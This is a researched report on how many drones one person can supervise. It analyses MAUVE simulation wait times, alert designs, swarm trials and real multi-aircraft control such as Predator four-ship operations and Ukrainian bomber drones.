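A drone's performance may drop suddenly, as when a sensor fails, or slowly, as when a navigation error builds up. For a MAUVE drone that has reached its target on schedule, neglect time ends when the arming window opens. The planned 30 seconds of circling before then don't lower its performance, because it doesn't need anything from the operator yet.

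Each drone takes up 30 seconds of this operator's time in every 210, or about 14%, so seven would leave no spare time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance became significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Mitchell and colleagues give the same limit and cite older work for it, including a 1978 analysis of air traffic controllers' workload. With that limit, the maximum here falls from seven drones to 4.9, or four in practice.

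### Adding the time drones spend waiting

The original formula assumes that the operator notices every problem at once and is always free to deal with it. Cummings and Mitchell relaxed this assumption by dividing a drone's wait time into three parts:

- **Interaction:** the operator is already working on the drone but has not yet solved the problem.
- **Queueing:** the operator is busy with another drone and turns to this one straight afterwards.
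- **Unnoticed need:** the drone needs help, but the operator doesn't realise it.

Suppose drone A needs a new route at 12:00:00. The operator starts immediately and finishes at 12:00:30, so A has 30 seconds of interaction waiting. Drone B needs help at 12:00:10 and waits in the queue for 20 seconds until the operator finishes with A. Drone C's window closes at 12:01:10, when the operator has nothing else to do, but the operator doesn't spot the circling drone until 12:02:10, so C has 60 seconds of unnoticed need.

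Interaction waiting is already part of *IT*, so the revised formula adds only the other two parts, together called *WT*:

*FO* = *NT*/(*IT* + *WT*) + 1.

In the earlier example, an extra 30 seconds of waiting each time a drone needs help reduces the fan-out from seven to four (180/60 + 1).

The reasoning is sounder for waits caused by unnoticed need than for waits in a queue. An operator who sits idle because they haven't noticed a stuck drone loses working time. But when drone B is in the queue, the operator is busy with drone A, and the formula already counts that work in *IT*. Adding B's wait penalises the delay, which is reasonable if delays matter, but it doesn't strictly measure the operator's time. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as a more cautious upper limit, not an exact prediction of how many drones someone can handle.

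### What the MAUVE sessions showed

The table shows the average waiting time in a 30-minute session (Cummings and Mitchell) and its correlation with the performance score (Mitchell and colleagues).

| Type of waiting | Average per session | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 81.5 seconds | −0.26 |
| Queueing | 35.0 seconds | −0.59 |
| Unnoticed need | 263.7 seconds | −0.89 |

Most waiting occurred because operators had not noticed that they were needed. This accounted for 63% of waiting in the quiet session and 72% in the busy one, while queueing rose from 5% to 11%. Operators were slow to solve problems more often than they were slow to notice them, but each delay in noticing lasted many times longer. Waiting due to unnoticed problems ranged from 10 seconds in one individual session to almost 14 minutes in another.

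Using data from the busy session, Cummings and Mitchell found that including wait times lowered predicted capacity by 36% at the super active level of decision support, where firing was automatic, and by up to 67% at other levels. Some drop was inevitable because the formula adds wait times to the denominator. The size of the drop is informative, but it doesn't test the formula. Every MAUVE operator had four drones, so the experiment could not show whether people begin to fail at the predicted number.

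"Unnoticed" may also be too strong a word for some of this waiting. The researchers assumed that an operator was attending to whichever drone was selected on the screen. According to Mitchell and colleagues, they generally counted a wait as unnoticed if it fitted neither of the other two categories. A wait could therefore be counted as unnoticed even if the operator had knowingly given up on the drone, or had flown it through a threat area on purpose to reach a target in time.

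The hold rule also added to the total wait time, because a drone circling over a missed target kept waiting until the operator sent it on. Automatic release would have ended this wait when the window closed. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that, however autonomous drones become, the need to stay aware of events will clearly limit how many one person can supervise. Some limit is likely, but it could probably be higher than MAUVE suggests, because part of the measured waiting came from a rule that a designer could change. The researchers do not report how much of the unnoticed waiting happened over missed targets, so the size of this effect is unknown.

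### Did unnoticed waiting cause the low scores?

Much of this very strong correlation (−0.89) may come from how the researchers measured wait time and score, because the same mistakes raised wait time and lowered the score. A missed target automatically added 30 seconds of wait time and lost the operator the points for that target. A missed damage check added 45 seconds and lost 22.5 or 45 points. In a threat area, a drone accumulated wait time until the operator planned a way out, and each hit deducted points.

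Participants missed about three targets in an average session. Those misses would have added about 90 seconds of waiting, or roughly a quarter of the total across all three types. The overlap is substantial even without counting threat areas and damage checks.

Combining the sessions also makes the relationship look stronger. Judging by the published *p*-values, the researchers again seem to have counted each person's two sessions separately. The busy session increased unnoticed waiting and lowered scores, so the combined data would show a negative correlation even if waiting and scores were unrelated within each session.

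Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation does not prove that waiting caused poor performance. Waiting probably did some harm, since a drone waiting unnoticed cannot fire and may reach its next target late. To measure that harm, researchers could alert half the operators in an experiment to stalled drones and compare how many later targets each group destroyed.

### Waiting grows with the number of drones

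The revised formula uses a fixed value for *WT*, but adding drones lengthens the queue. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can show how quickly the problem grows. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes how a US Navy research team applied it to a simulated attack on an oil platform. In the model, tasks are the customers and the operator is one of the servers. When an underwater vehicle reaches an enemy, the enemy's icon flashes until the operator orders the attack, much as a MAUVE drone circles until someone fires.

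The next table applies a standard queueing model to the earlier example. On average, each drone works alone for 180 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of help, with both times varying at random. The operator notices every request immediately and takes them in order. The 16-second limit is MAUVE's latest safe time to start a manual shot, counted from when the arming window opens.

| Drones | Time operator is busy | Average wait in queue | Chance of waiting over 16 seconds | Revised fan-out |
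|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 4 seconds | 8% | 6.3 |
| 3 | 41% | 10 seconds | 18% | 5.5 |
| 4 | 53% | 16 seconds | 28% | 4.9 |
| 5 | 64% | 25 seconds | 38% | 4.3 |
| 6 | 74% | 35 seconds | 49% | 3.8 |
| 7 | 81% | 48 seconds | 60% | 3.3 |

If one operator supervised seven drones, as the original formula allows, three in five requests would wait too long. With four drones, more than a quarter of requests would still wait too long, even though the operator would be idle almost half the time. This is because two drones can need attention in the same half-minute.

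The last column shows that the revised formula's capacity estimate depends on how many drones were in the test. The estimate would be six if queueing were measured with two drones, and three if it were measured with seven. It matches the number of drones tested only between four and five. MAUVE measured waiting only with four drones, so its capacity estimates could change if the experiment used two or eight.

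Real missions can be easier or harder to supervise than this model suggests. A planner can space out attack times, and a sensible operator will deal with a drone whose window is about to close before answering a routine request. But new orders often arrive in clusters, and people don't notice every problem immediately.

Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, argue that average neglect and interaction times are too crude to predict much of what happens. Their model estimates how a vehicle's condition changes with and without attention, how long the operator takes to choose the next vehicle, and which one the operator chooses. It then uses these probabilities to simulate the whole mission. They report that the model accurately described the results of a simulated search and rescue task and could predict the effect of changes to the interface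 and the vehicles' autonomy.

Choosing the next drone takes time partly because the operator has to remember what it was doing and work out what has changed. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure how long this took in MAUVE because their software recorded when an operator selected a drone, but not when the operator understood its situation.

### When several windows open together

When several drones are all waiting to fire, the operator's busiest moment matters more than the average workload. Suppose several MAUVE drones are circling their targets, and all their arming windows open at 12:00:30. The operator can arm one drone and turn to the next while the first weapon gets ready. Firing can begin at 12:00:40, and the operator must give each fire command by 12:00:53 to be sure that firing finishes in time.

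If each command (selecting a drone and pressing a button) takes three seconds, the operator can arm four drones by 12:00:39 and fire them at 12:00:42, 12:00:45, 12:00:48 and 12:00:51. At four seconds per command, the operator has time for only three drones, and at five seconds, only two. These figures follow from MAUVE's timings and assume that the operator has already checked every target. If the operator also has to spend ten seconds reading a new order, they can no longer be sure of firing all four drones, even at three seconds per command.

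One operator might comfortably supervise seven drones if their firing windows are several minutes apart. Limiting how many drones can be due to fire at once would therefore be more useful to a mission planner than limiting the size of the fleet.

### What overloaded operators did

Mitchell and colleagues saw operators become overwhelmed only in the busy session. The quiet session had enough breaks for people to recover from a difficult period. Overloaded operators either ignored one or more drones or tried to supervise all four and missed most of their deadlines. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate each response with one person's session.

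In one case, a new target appeared and the operator became confused about how to route drone 2. After several wrong attempts over the next few minutes, the operator gave up on drone 2's targets. The drone circled over one target for more than seven minutes and missed the three left on its route. The operator kept drones 1 and 4 close to their best possible paths, and the other drones' performance did not suffer significantly. Mitchell and colleagues call this cognitive shedding, in which an operator drops part of the job to reduce the workload.

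The other operator left drone 2 circling for nearly five minutes before noticing, then tried to hit some of its later targets, but gave up halfway to the next one and sent the drone home. Meanwhile, drone 3 also circled for several minutes and then flew through a threat area, drone 4 missed a target, and drone 1 reached a target but did not fire in time. After the operator stopped trying to hit targets with drone 2, they controlled the other three much better.

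Both operators did better with three drones than with four. Two examples cannot establish a general limit of three, but they suggest that giving up one drone early can save the rest of a mission. Sending that drone home takes one command and satisfies the mission's highest priority, while leaving it over an air defence site for seven minutes risks losing it. Handing it to a colleague would be better still, if one is free.

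However, reducing the number of drones may not immediately relieve the operator. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), 34 people watched seven-second clips of simulated drone swarms. One drone vanished in each clip, and viewers had to report its colour and rate their workload. After a small cut in the swarm's size, they generally rated their workload the same as or higher than when the previous swarm had been equally small. For example, ten drones could feel harder to watch after a clip of twelve than after another clip of ten. This effect disappeared with larger cuts. The differences were modest, and watching a short clip is much simpler than running a strike, but an operator who gives up one drone may still feel overloaded for a while.

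### Twelve missiles and a hundred robots

Mitchell and colleagues compare MAUVE with an earlier study by Cummings and Guerlain, in which Navy personnel effectively managed up to 12 simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles that could be retargeted in flight. That is three times as many as in MAUVE, but a missile needs no help with stability or landing. The researchers expected the limit for drones to be lower because drones do more varied tasks and usually need some help with flight and navigation.

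A trial with about 100 robots seems to make these numbers obsolete. It was part of OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to develop swarms of air and ground robots for use in cities. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, report on the final exercise, held at a US Army training site in November 2021. Two commanders took turns directing the swarm through a virtual reality headset. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes the system of another team at the same exercise, which set out to test whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles.

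Physical sensors and an algorithm estimated the commanders' workload throughout. Workload exceeded the overload threshold in 3.2% of 12,181 estimates. Adams told Oregon State University (2024) that overload happened frequently, but only for a few minutes at a time, and that the commanders still completed their missions. ZME Science reports that the overloads often came from having to devise new tactics or reconsider who was doing what, more than from the number of robots.

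A few minutes of overload would be much more serious in MAUVE. A robot surveying a building can carry on while its commander is busy, but the arming and firing windows for a strike drone in MAUVE last 30 seconds in total. The swarm's commander also didn't have to approve a hundred separate shots. Printed tags represented enemies and other objects, and recognising a tag triggered the robot's response. The trial is good evidence that one person can direct a large swarm, but it doesn't show how many weapon releases that person could judge.

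A simulation of delivery drones produced a similarly high number, but for a different reason. In Adams, Sanchez and colleagues' *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), pilots supervised either 25 to 30 or 80 to 100 simulated drones from the delivery company Wing. Overall workload did not differ significantly between the two fleet sizes and mostly stayed in the normal range. The drones handled their own flights, while the pilots watched for crewed aircraft and bad weather. A pilot could pause operations for the whole fleet with one decision, so extra drones added little work.

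The report overstates its results when it says they "debunk" the theory that more drones harm a pilot's performance. Every pilot did the session with more drones second, so practice could have hidden some of the extra difficulty. The eye-tracking data for that session came from only six pilots, and a study that small can easily miss a real difference. The result is believable for highly automated deliveries, but it is of little use for judging drones that each need a separate decision to fire.

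What a person supervises therefore matters as much as how many. Twelve missiles, four strike drones and a hundred delivery drones need different amounts of attention. The studies also used different standards of success. Operators in one study had to hit targets within seconds, while another mainly measured workload. Hunt and colleagues conclude that fan-out, the number of robots one person can control, varies so much with the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour that a universal number is impractical.

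### Drones that coordinate with one another

Fan-out is based on the assumption that drones are independent, so that each new one adds separate work. Crandall and Cummings (2007) state this assumption explicitly. Crandall, Cummings and Nehme also assume that the operator deals with vehicles one at a time rather than as a group.

The OFFSET swarm didn't fit either assumption. A commander could order a group to survey a building without choosing the robots in the group. Software selected suitable robots nearby, and the robots planned their own routes. For some tasks they also shared their positions to avoid one another. When a drone's battery ran low, another could replace it automatically. Adams and colleagues therefore measured the work of directing groups, and the ratio of a hundred robots to one commander is a misleading guide to how much attention each robot received.

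If one order controls ten drones, the interaction time that matters is the group's, not each drone's. Suppose a group needs 30 seconds of attention after every 180 seconds of independent work. The original formula then allows seven groups, for a total of seven drones if each group has one, or seventy if each has ten. The number of drones hardly matters until they create problems that the group cannot solve.

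Coordination can also create work for the operator. If one drone must destroy a radar before three others can pass, a missed shot delays all four. An operator who changes one drone's attack time has to check the whole group. A shared software fault could make many drones need help at once, whereas independent drones would usually fail at different times.

Recent simulations involve even larger teams. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes software that coordinates 200 simulated aircraft, with people setting goals and limits for the team instead of steering each one. In one comparison, further training raised the share of successful missions from 56% to 70%, but the share with a collision also rose, from 2.1% to 3.9%. These results measure the software's performance, not a supervisor's workload, so they don't show that one person can supervise 200 aircraft.

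Coordination among strike drones can remove much of the routing and scheduling work, but it doesn't reduce the number of firing decisions if a person must judge every shot. If each judgement takes 20 seconds and the operator can be busy 70% of the time, the operator can make at most 126 judgements an hour, however many drones send requests. The number is lower if many of the firing windows open at the same time.

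## Which displays and alerts show that a drone is waiting?

Operators in MAUVE lost far more time to drones they had not noticed than to drones they were working on, partly because a drone that is circling early looks the same on the map as one that has missed its shot.

### How MAUVE marked a waiting drone

MAUVE gives each action a colour: blue for flying to a target, orange for loitering, yellow for arming, red for firing, brown for checking damage and green for returning to base. The timeline uses the same colours for the actions the schedule requires. It has four rows, one per drone, with the drone's icon on the left and the next 15 minutes to its right. Yellow and red blocks mark the arming and firing windows, and a small black rectangle marks the drone's expected arrival at each target.

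Mitchell and colleagues point out that this layout makes a missed action easy to spot. If a drone's icon and the block beside it have different colours, the drone isn't doing what the schedule requires. An orange icon beside a yellow block means the drone should be arming, and one beside a red block means it should be firing. The operator can check all four drones by looking down the left edge, without reading any times. The manual group instead had a table whose "Next Expected Action" column listed each drone's next job and when it was due.

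A drone that is ready to arm or fire also sends a message in bold text, but without a sound. MAUVE plays sounds only for orders from commanders, drones under fire and refusals of a later firing window. Commanders refused almost half of the requests for a later window, so a typical operator heard about five refusal alerts in a session.

The table shows how these cues change while a drone circles a target and nobody gives a command.

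| Cue | Before the arming window | During the windows | After the firing window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone on the map | Orange | Orange | Orange |
| Target on the map | Red | Red | Grey |
| Timeline | A yellow block is approaching | A yellow or red block is beside the orange icon | The missed block has gone |
| Arm button | Off | On, if enough time remains | Off |
| Drone's messages | No request for action | Ready to arm or fire, in silent bold text | No alert for the missed shot |

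The cues that a drone is waiting are clearest while the operator still has time to keep the shot from being lost. After that, the main sign is a grey target underneath the drone, which is easy to overlook on a crowded map.

The time that drones waited unnoticed did not differ significantly between the four levels of support (*p* = 0.144), so the experiment did not show that the timeline shortened it. In the busy session, the active group, who had a timeline with highlighted clashes, left drones unnoticed for longer than the manual group, who had a table. That difference was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.091), and each group had three people.

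### Watching the timeline instead of the map

Operators in the passive and active groups looked for yellow or red blocks close to the black line that marked the present, then turned to whichever drone had one coming up. They got their drones to targets on time about as well as the other groups did. But many of them rarely looked at the map, which was the only display that showed the threat areas. Psychologists call this attentional tunnelling, which means concentrating on one source of information so closely that others go unwatched.

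The same habit could cause an operator to miss a stalled drone. Suppose a drone misses its first target at 12:01:00 and keeps circling. The arming window for its second target opens at 12:04:30, and a yellow block appears beside the drone's orange icon. The colours would be the same if the drone were waiting over the second target. An operator who relies on them will try to arm the drone and discover only when the button doesn't work that it is still at the first target, several minutes' flight away. Some participants made this mistake. The black arrival marker would have been well to the right of the open window and could have warned them, but they were looking at the coloured blocks.

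The manual group kept turning their heads between two screens, the observers noticed, because their table gave clock times and the mission clock was on the map screen. The super active group also seemed to depend less on the timeline, because the computer armed and fired for them. The observers didn't measure where people looked, but their impressions suggest that designers should put some of the timing information on the map. For instance, each circling drone could show a countdown to its firing deadline, then a count of the seconds since it missed the deadline. Operators could then tell an early drone from a stalled one on the same screen that shows the threats.

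### Previewing a change to the schedule

Brzezinski and Cummings redesigned the active display to use less highlighting, with dashed boxes around only the targets involved in a clash. They also added StarVis, a small diagram for each drone that summarises the problems in its next 15 minutes.

A plain grey rectangle means the software predicts no problems. Triangles extend from its left half for late arrivals and from its right half for clashes with other drones. They point upwards for high-priority targets, sideways for medium and downwards for low, and a taller triangle means more targets are affected. The operator can tick a target to preview what would happen if commanders delayed it. Yellow triangles then show the problems that would remain or arise.

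The researchers built two versions. The local version previews how a delay would affect one drone's schedule. The operator can tick one target for each drone, so if two drones clash, the operator can easily compare delaying one with delaying the other. The "quasi-global" version combines several delays and shows their effect on all four drones, but it can't show alternatives side by side, and the real result also depends on the order in which the operator requests the delays. Cummings and Brzezinski note that the quasi-global version seems better in theory. But the local version may be closer to how people think about a schedule, and in a fast-changing mission a good-enough plan that people understand quickly may be preferable.

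Fifteen students and young professionals, none with military experience, each used one of the two versions or a plain timeline, so each display had about five users. The local group scored higher than the timeline group (*p* = 0.028) and the quasi-global group (*p* = 0.003). It also had better situation awareness than the timeline group (*p* = 0.004) and the quasi-global group (*p* = 0.013). Its awareness stayed about the same in the busy session, while awareness in the other two groups fell sharply. Nobody in the local group struck a withdrawn target. The quasi-global group made the most wrong strikes, though the differences were not statistically significant. Overall, it did no better than the timeline group.

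Brzezinski and Cummings think that the quasi-global display gave people more information than they could process. The correlations fit that explanation. In the timeline and local groups, people who eliminated more late arrivals scored higher (*r* = 0.72 in both), but in the quasi-global group the two were almost unrelated (*r* = 0.10). That group also had the strongest link between making many requests and scoring badly (*r* = −0.79). These figures are rough because there were so few people, but they suggest that the quasi-global group's effort on the schedule did little to raise its scores.

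StarVis shows only indirectly that a drone is waiting. While the drone circles, its expected arrival at the next target gets later, and a triangle appears on the left once the drone would arrive with too little time left to arm and fire. With MAUVE's timings, the triangle appears roughly 46 to 54 seconds after the window closes on a low- or medium-priority target.

The awareness score included how long drones circled over missed or withdrawn targets. Circling for up to 30 seconds earned the top mark, and circling for 200 seconds or more earned the lowest. But the researchers combined this time with three other measures, so it is unclear whether the local display helped people spot the circling drones sooner.

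### Alerts that people can hear

The operator has to divide visual attention among all these displays. Two later MIT experiments used a modified version of MAUVE to test whether sound or touch could convey some of the information instead. Simulated wind slowed drones or blew them off course, and in each session participants had to correct four late arrivals and four course drifts. They also listened to radio chatter and clicked a button whenever they heard the word "push".

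In the first experiment, which tested sound displays, Graham and Cummings (2007, *Assessing the Impact of Auditory Peripheral Displays for UAV Operators*) recruited 44 military personnel and analysed results from 39. Each participant supervised one drone in one session and four in the other.

For each kind of problem, participants heard either a single beep when it began or a continuous sound that reflected the drones' current state. The continuous sound for drift pulsed more slowly and deeply as a drone moved further off course. The continuous sound for lateness was a steady major chord when the drones were on time. It changed to a minor chord for a late arrival at a low-priority target and to a harsher interval for a late arrival at a more important one. The researchers tested all four combinations of beeps and continuous sounds.

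People corrected drift faster with the continuous sound (*p* = 0.01). For late arrivals, the continuous sound had no clear advantage over a beep unless the drift sound was also continuous. People who had a continuous sound for drift but only a beep for late arrivals reacted more slowly than everyone else. Graham and Cummings think the drift sound masked the beep.

The beeps lasted only about 8 milliseconds for drift and 18 for lateness. Participants might have easily heard a half-second alarm, so the experiment is weak evidence against ordinary alarms. Sixteen participants asked for something longer or more repetitive than a single beep. But many disliked the continuous sounds, and some, including Air Force pilots, did not want to listen to noise for hours every day.

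Participants also reacted more slowly with four drones than with one, although both sessions contained the same number of problems. The difference was clear for late arrivals (*p* < 0.001) and marginal for drift (*p* = 0.08). An alert can make someone aware of a problem, but with several drones they still have to find which drone has it.

### Alerts that people can feel

Alerts delivered by touch don't compete with the radio. *Assessing the Impact of Haptic Peripheral Displays for UAV Operators* (Donmez, Graham and Cummings, 2008) describes a pilot study in which an inflatable vest signalled late arrivals and a vibrating wristband signalled drift. The study analysed data from 12 people, each supervising four drones. Most of them worked in the researchers' own laboratory.

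In the continuous condition, the vest stayed inflated until the operator dealt with the late arrival, and the wristband buzzed more strongly and more often as a drone drifted further. In the brief condition, the vest inflated for two seconds, and the wristband buzzed for 0.6 seconds once a drone was ten degrees off course. Operators corrected drift 2.46 seconds faster with continuous signals, but dealt with late arrivals 1.74 seconds faster with brief ones. Donmez and colleagues conclude that continuous signals suit gradual changes and brief signals suit sudden events.

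The researchers excluded five responses to late arrivals that took between 34 and 42 seconds, four of them from the brief condition. Including them would eliminate the brief signal's 1.74-second advantage. There were reasons to exclude them, since one participant could barely feel the vest and another's vest inflated more slowly than usual. But a real operator may also fail to feel a brief signal, and a signal that continues until somebody responds gives them another chance to notice it. Participants generally suggested keeping the vest inflated until the operator had dealt with the late arrival.

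In the continuous condition, the vest also inflated more for more important targets, but people couldn't tell the levels apart. Most preferred the brief buzz on the wrist even though they performed better with the continuous one. Several suggested a compromise in which the wristband stays still until a drone is clearly off course, then buzzes more strongly as the problem grows.

Both experiments compared types of alert, but neither included a session without alerts, so they did not measure how much alerts help. Other research gives some reason to prefer touch alerts for busy operators. Donmez and colleagues cite an analysis of 43 studies in which adding sound to a visual display worked best for single tasks at moderate workload, while adding touch worked better for several tasks at high workload.

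In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people to monitor a self-driving car and an autonomous drone, one vehicle at a time. In the aerial trials, up to three other drones flew towards theirs from 14 possible positions at three heights. Participants had camera views, a vest that vibrated to show where the hazards were, or both. When they had only the vest, the screens were off.

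People rated their situation awareness higher with the vest, with or without the screens, than with the cameras alone, and their workload did not rise. They found the drone harder to monitor than the car. The vest had an unfair advantage because the computer supplied the location of each hazard, while people using only the cameras had to find the hazards themselves. Wang and colleagues also cite evidence that this kind of self-rating reflects confidence more than accurate knowledge.

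The experiment suggests that a vibrating vest could help an operator locate a problem. With several strike drones, a buzz on the left could mean drone 1 and a buzz on the right drone 4. The operator would still need to look at the target before firing, to check, for example, whether a bus has stopped beside it.

### Choosing the next drone for the operator

Software can also work out which waiting drone the operator should help first. *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment* (Lim, Choi and Yang, 2019) tested this with 30 volunteers at a university in Seoul, who each supervised six simulated drones on reconnaissance and strike missions. When a drone entered a mission area, the operator had to inspect a photograph before the drone left. In a strike task, the operator clicked "Fire" if the photograph contained a target and "Abort" if it didn't.

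The standard control station already had a bar showing how much time each drone had left. The new station turned the bar red in the last five seconds, gave the drone's control panel a matching colour and showed the remaining time there too. It also recommended which drone to deal with first, based on the time each drone had left, how long the operator usually took and where an eye tracker showed the operator was looking.

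Suppose an operator needs three seconds per task, and three drones have two, four and seven seconds left. It is too late to help the first drone, and the operator can help both of the others only by starting with the one that has four seconds left. The best choice is therefore the most urgent drone that the operator can still help. A MAUVE operator faces a similar choice when one firing window has six seconds left and another has fifteen.

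With the new station, people completed 97.3% of their tasks, compared with 95.4% on the standard one, and got 90.4% right, compared with 88.4%. Both differences were statistically significant, but each amounts to only about three more of the 170 tasks. Changes in pupil size also suggested a lower workload. About 7% of tasks were completed but wrong with either station, so the new features seem to have helped people reach drones in time without improving their judgement once they got there.

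Lim and colleagues introduced all the features at once, so the benefit may have come from the red bars and not the eye tracking. Still, eye tracking could show when an operator is looking at a different drone from the one they selected, which MAUVE's software could not do. The system could then skip the alert if the operator was already looking at the stalled drone, and strengthen it if they were not.

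Lim and colleagues spread the six drones' panels over three monitors. A designer could instead put the images in a queue on one screen, with the most urgent at the front. The operator would not have to search, but would see less of what the other drones were doing, so an error in the ranking would be harder to catch. A small list of the drones still waiting, with their deadlines, would let the operator overrule the computer's ranking.

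### When an alert helps and when it gets in the way

A MAUVE operator who sends a stalled drone on within 30 seconds of a missed window still has a normal chance at the next target. People in the sound and touch experiments responded within about 20 seconds on average, and often much sooner, so an alert when the window closes could keep the operator from missing the next target too.

Saving the first shot is harder. The latest safe moment to start arming is 16 seconds after the arming window opens, so an alert has to come before then, and preferably a few seconds before the window opens. Alerting for every target would produce 19 alerts in half an hour, many of them for drones the operator was already watching. Alerting only for missed windows would produce far fewer, about one in MAUVE's quiet session and five in the busy one.

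Even a useful alert interrupts other work, and the operator needs time to return to it. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish between monitoring, when people expect interruptions, and concentrating on a task such as planning a route, when they become less sensitive to them. The software could use some of the 30 spare seconds to let an operator finish a route before it sounds an alert for a stalled drone. An order to spare a target can't be delayed, so it needs a different and more urgent sound.

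People also come to rely on alerts. Most participants in the sound experiment said they didn't look for drifting drones until they heard something, and some in the touch experiment waited for a signal before checking the screen. This frees their attention for other work while the alerts function, but if an alert fails, a drone could circle for longer than it would have if there had never been alerts. It helps to show the problem on the map as well.

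The most dangerous alert would be one that encourages a wrong strike. MAUVE's drones send a ready-to-fire message based on their position and the time, even if commanders have withdrawn the target. Adding a loud sound to that message would make operators reach for the fire button faster without giving them any more reason to fire. It would be safer to alert the operator that the drone needs a decision and to show the latest order for that target beside the buttons for firing and moving on.

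## How do real multi-drone systems divide the work?

Real systems usually let one person supervise several drones while they travel or keep watch, then have that person focus on one drone for a strike. MAUVE's operators had a harder job, because several of their drones could need a command within the same minute.

Four questions make real systems easier to compare: how many drones each person handles, who selects the target, who releases the weapon, and what a drone does if no command comes. The last is the hardest to answer from public sources. Armed forces and manufacturers rarely disclose this behavior, probably because an enemy could exploit it.

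### One pilot, four Predators

In 2005, the US Air Force tested whether one pilot could fly four Predators at once. The pilot could attack with one aircraft while the others flew nearby "on standby status", according to the Air Force's *Predators fly first four-ship sorties*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now, the Predator Four-Ship* describes the others as orbiting the area.

This resembles the hold rule, except that only flying and weapons use had to wait while the pilot was busy. Each Predator kept its own sensor operator, who went on using the camera.

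A Nevada squadron flew the system in support of the Iraq war in 2006, according to Nellis Air Force Base's *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system*. The squadron's pilots trained partly on live missions. They had worked up to three aircraft each and expected to reach four by January 2007.

Yet multi-aircraft control didn't become normal practice. In May 2009, the Air Force still flew each Predator with its own crew and ground station, and its chief of staff was calling for pilots to fly more than one, SatNews reported in *Multiple “Flying Remotely By The Seat Of Their Fatigue Pants”* (2009). That same month, the U.S. Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) mentioned thousands of combat hours under multi-aircraft control, but proposed giving one pilot four aircraft only for "benign operations", meaning uneventful ones. Much of the expected saving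 came from transit, which could take several hours a day for each aircraft. The planners hoped to cut the number of operators needed for transit by up to 40%.

A decade later, a director at General Atomics, which makes the Predator, told Jane's that the company's earlier multi-aircraft system had not caught on. The new version let one pilot control several MQ-9 Reapers, the Predator's larger successor, during transit and routine surveillance.

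### Why the practice faded

No single official explanation is available, but research at the Air Force's graduate school suggests several likely reasons. In *Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control*, McGrogan and Schneider (2011) built a computer model of a Predator pilot's workload. They used feedback from serving pilots to set a limit of 60 on the model's scale, above which performance might suffer over long periods.

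The simulated pilot's workload stayed below 25 for 91% of the time with one or two aircraft on quiet missions. With four, it exceeded 60 for 21% of the time, even though nothing unusual was happening. When the researchers added a demanding event, workload regularly passed 100 because tasks overlapped and the pilot had to keep communicating. These figures come from a model rather than real flights, but they fit the Air Force's decision to limit its plans to benign operations.

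One remedy was a prototype ground station with a second pilot's seat, so that an on-call pilot could take over one or more aircraft in an emergency. That would have protected the other missions, but the Air Force would still have had to staff the on-call position, which would have offset some of the reduction in pilots.

Each extra aircraft also saved fewer pilots than the one before. Assuming that workload imposed no limit, McGrogan and Schneider estimated that giving each pilot two aircraft would reduce the number of pilots by 45%, three by 60% and four by 67%. The workload model predicted the most trouble at four aircraft, where the additional saving was smallest.

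Savings across the whole crew were smaller still, because each aircraft also needed a sensor operator and a mission intelligence coordinator, who passes information between the crew and people outside. Four ordinary crews of three make 12 people. Sharing one pilot among the four aircraft reduces that to nine, a saving of 25%.

Shift changes also took time. In *Streamlining the Change-Over Protocol for the RPA Mission Intelligence Coordinator*, Machuca (2012) cites an estimate that handovers can take up to 10% of a pilot's mission time with one aircraft. If a pilot took over four aircraft in turn, and each handover took as long, the total could reach 40%. Machuca redesigned the intelligence coordinator's handover, and in simulations the new version could take as little as a third of the time.

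In all these plans, a person remained responsible for the strike. At Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where one console could handle four Predators, an Air Force general said sensor operators could do simple monitoring and the pilot would take over for an airstrike, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The magazine separately reported that a colonel who wanted to end the practice of one pilot per aircraft still expected a human to decide on airstrikes.

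### Weapons that circle or change target

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a built-in warhead. It circles until it has a target, then flies into the target. The manufacturers of Israel's Harop and the American Switchblade advertise a control that lets the operator abort an attack under way and try again later.

With an abort control, a munition waits until the operator commits it to an attack, then strikes unless the operator aborts in the last few seconds. If the link fails during those seconds, the operator can no longer abort. An operator who has to watch each attack to the end also cannot properly judge two at once, so the control works best with one munition attacking at a time.

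The Harpy, an older Israeli munition, searches an area for radar signals and attacks the radar it finds. The people who launch it approve the type of target and the area, but no operator needs to choose the particular radar.

The Tomahawk cruise missile has a different default. Unless it gets a new order, it normally continues to the target it had at launch, so launching it is the decision to strike, and later commands only change that decision. The version that entered US Navy service in 2004 has a satellite link, so controllers can send it to another target in flight, and it can circle while they decide. The default probably helped the Navy personnel who managed 12 simulated Tomahawks in the earlier experiment, since a missile on a valid course required no further action.

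In the 2010s, DARPA ran a programme called CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment), in which one person supervised a team of drones that shared information and divided tasks among themselves. In tests in Arizona, the drones continued the mission plan when communications failed, whereas a MAUVE drone would have stayed over its target. CODE's approach is easy to accept for searching an area, but much harder to accept if the remaining plan includes a strike that nobody has confirmed.

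### Five bombers over Ukraine

Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit, currently comes closest to having one person supervise several strike drones. It uses route-planning software to assign up to five heavy bomber drones to one pilot, who connects for a few minutes to line up each strike, according to Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*.

Having one pilot supervise several drones saves pilot time on the journey. A target may be 35 to 60 kilometres from the launch site, and a bomber takes more than 25 minutes to fly each way, so a pilot who flies only one drone spends most of their time on transit.

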